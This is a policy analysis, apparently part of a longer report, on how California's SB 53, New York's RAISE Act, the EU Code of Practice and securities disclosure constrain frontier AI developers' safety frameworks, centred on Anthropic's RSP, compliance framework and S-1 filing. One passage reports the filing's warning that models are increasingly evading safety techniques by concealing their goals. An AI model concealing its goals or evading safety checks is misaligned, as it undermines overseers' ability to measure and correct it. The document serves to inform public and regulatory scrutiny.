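Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has limited what the largest AI developers can do with their published frameworks. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk, including their thresholds, safeguards and internal use of models. They must review the framework at least once a year.

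The company may change the framework whenever it wants. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making the change. The law doesn't require the justification to be good. In 2023 Anthropic set itself a stricter rule, to publish changes before acting on them.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks. It prohibits all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The wording does not limit either ban to formal documents, so they could apply to an announcement post, a chief executive's speech or an FAQ. A misleading launch-time explanation may therefore break the law even if the framework itself is accurate.

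The ban does not apply to a statement that a company made both in good faith and in a way that was "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely believes an absurd reading gets no protection. The exception covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly misread its own rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the exception could protect what it said about the rule, but not a failure to follow it.

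Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Gallagher considers this a weak deterrent for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law's demands were to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation of OpenAI.

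New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

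The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on the substance. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them with fines since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days.

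The European code also contains something like a commitment to pause. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable but must justify them, and a regulator enforces the condition. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from the RSP while remaining a signatory to this code.

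### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

California's law requires Anthropic to follow the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025, but not the RSP, which is a separate document. Anthropic had previously listed only the RSP on its page about voluntary commitments, but by July 2026 it listed both there.

Gallagher objects that the compliance framework, which has legal force, defines levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises are therefore in a separate document that has no legal force. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

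It is reasonable for a company to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from its legal one. If every ambitious sentence in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would remove them. A separate voluntary policy lets the company promise more than the law requires and experiment with new ideas. But this only helps outsiders if the company is clear about which promises it can drop without legal consequences. Someone who hears that California requires Anthropic to follow its published safety framework could easily assume that this means the RSP.

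Even if Anthropic had used the RSP for compliance, it could still have dropped the pause commitment by adopting version 3.0 as a material change. It published its reasons the same day, well within the 30 days. But using the RSP would have let the attorney general ask whether Anthropic was following the old policy in the eight weeks before the change, including in its judgment that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold.

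The broader ban on misleading statements applies to the RSP whichever document Anthropic uses for compliance, because the RSP is about managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic called a commitment in the RSP firm while planning to drop it, a regulator could ask whether that was misleading.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have a strong reason to be careful about their promises. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement, usually without proving that they relied on it. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague expressions of good intent. A company preparing a registration statement therefore tends to warn about risks in detail and keep its statements of principle general.

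On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, refers to the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" and says that its legal form is consistent with that commitment. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The commitment to safety and responsibility has no threshold and no required response, so it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken it, or to know when the company had changed it.

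Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their goals, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Such a decline would be a serious problem for any if-then commitment, which depends on tests to show when a model has crossed a threshold.

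According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic also warned that its stance on safety could hurt its business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In 2023, it had told governments about its policy to show that it was responsible, but now it was telling investors that the same reputation could cost them money. Both claims can be true, but neither gives the full picture on its own.

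Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded from the filing that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The filing also helps show who could change the policy again. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, but a company controlled by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Board approval and a role for the Trust are among the few formal barriers to weakening the RSP, so they protect outsiders only as far as these people allow. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the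 power to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

About five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced a halt that went further than Mowshowitz had expected, because Anthropic didn't wait for the rest of the industry. But the RSP doesn't require the halt, so the company can end it without revising the policy or explaining what an earlier promise meant.
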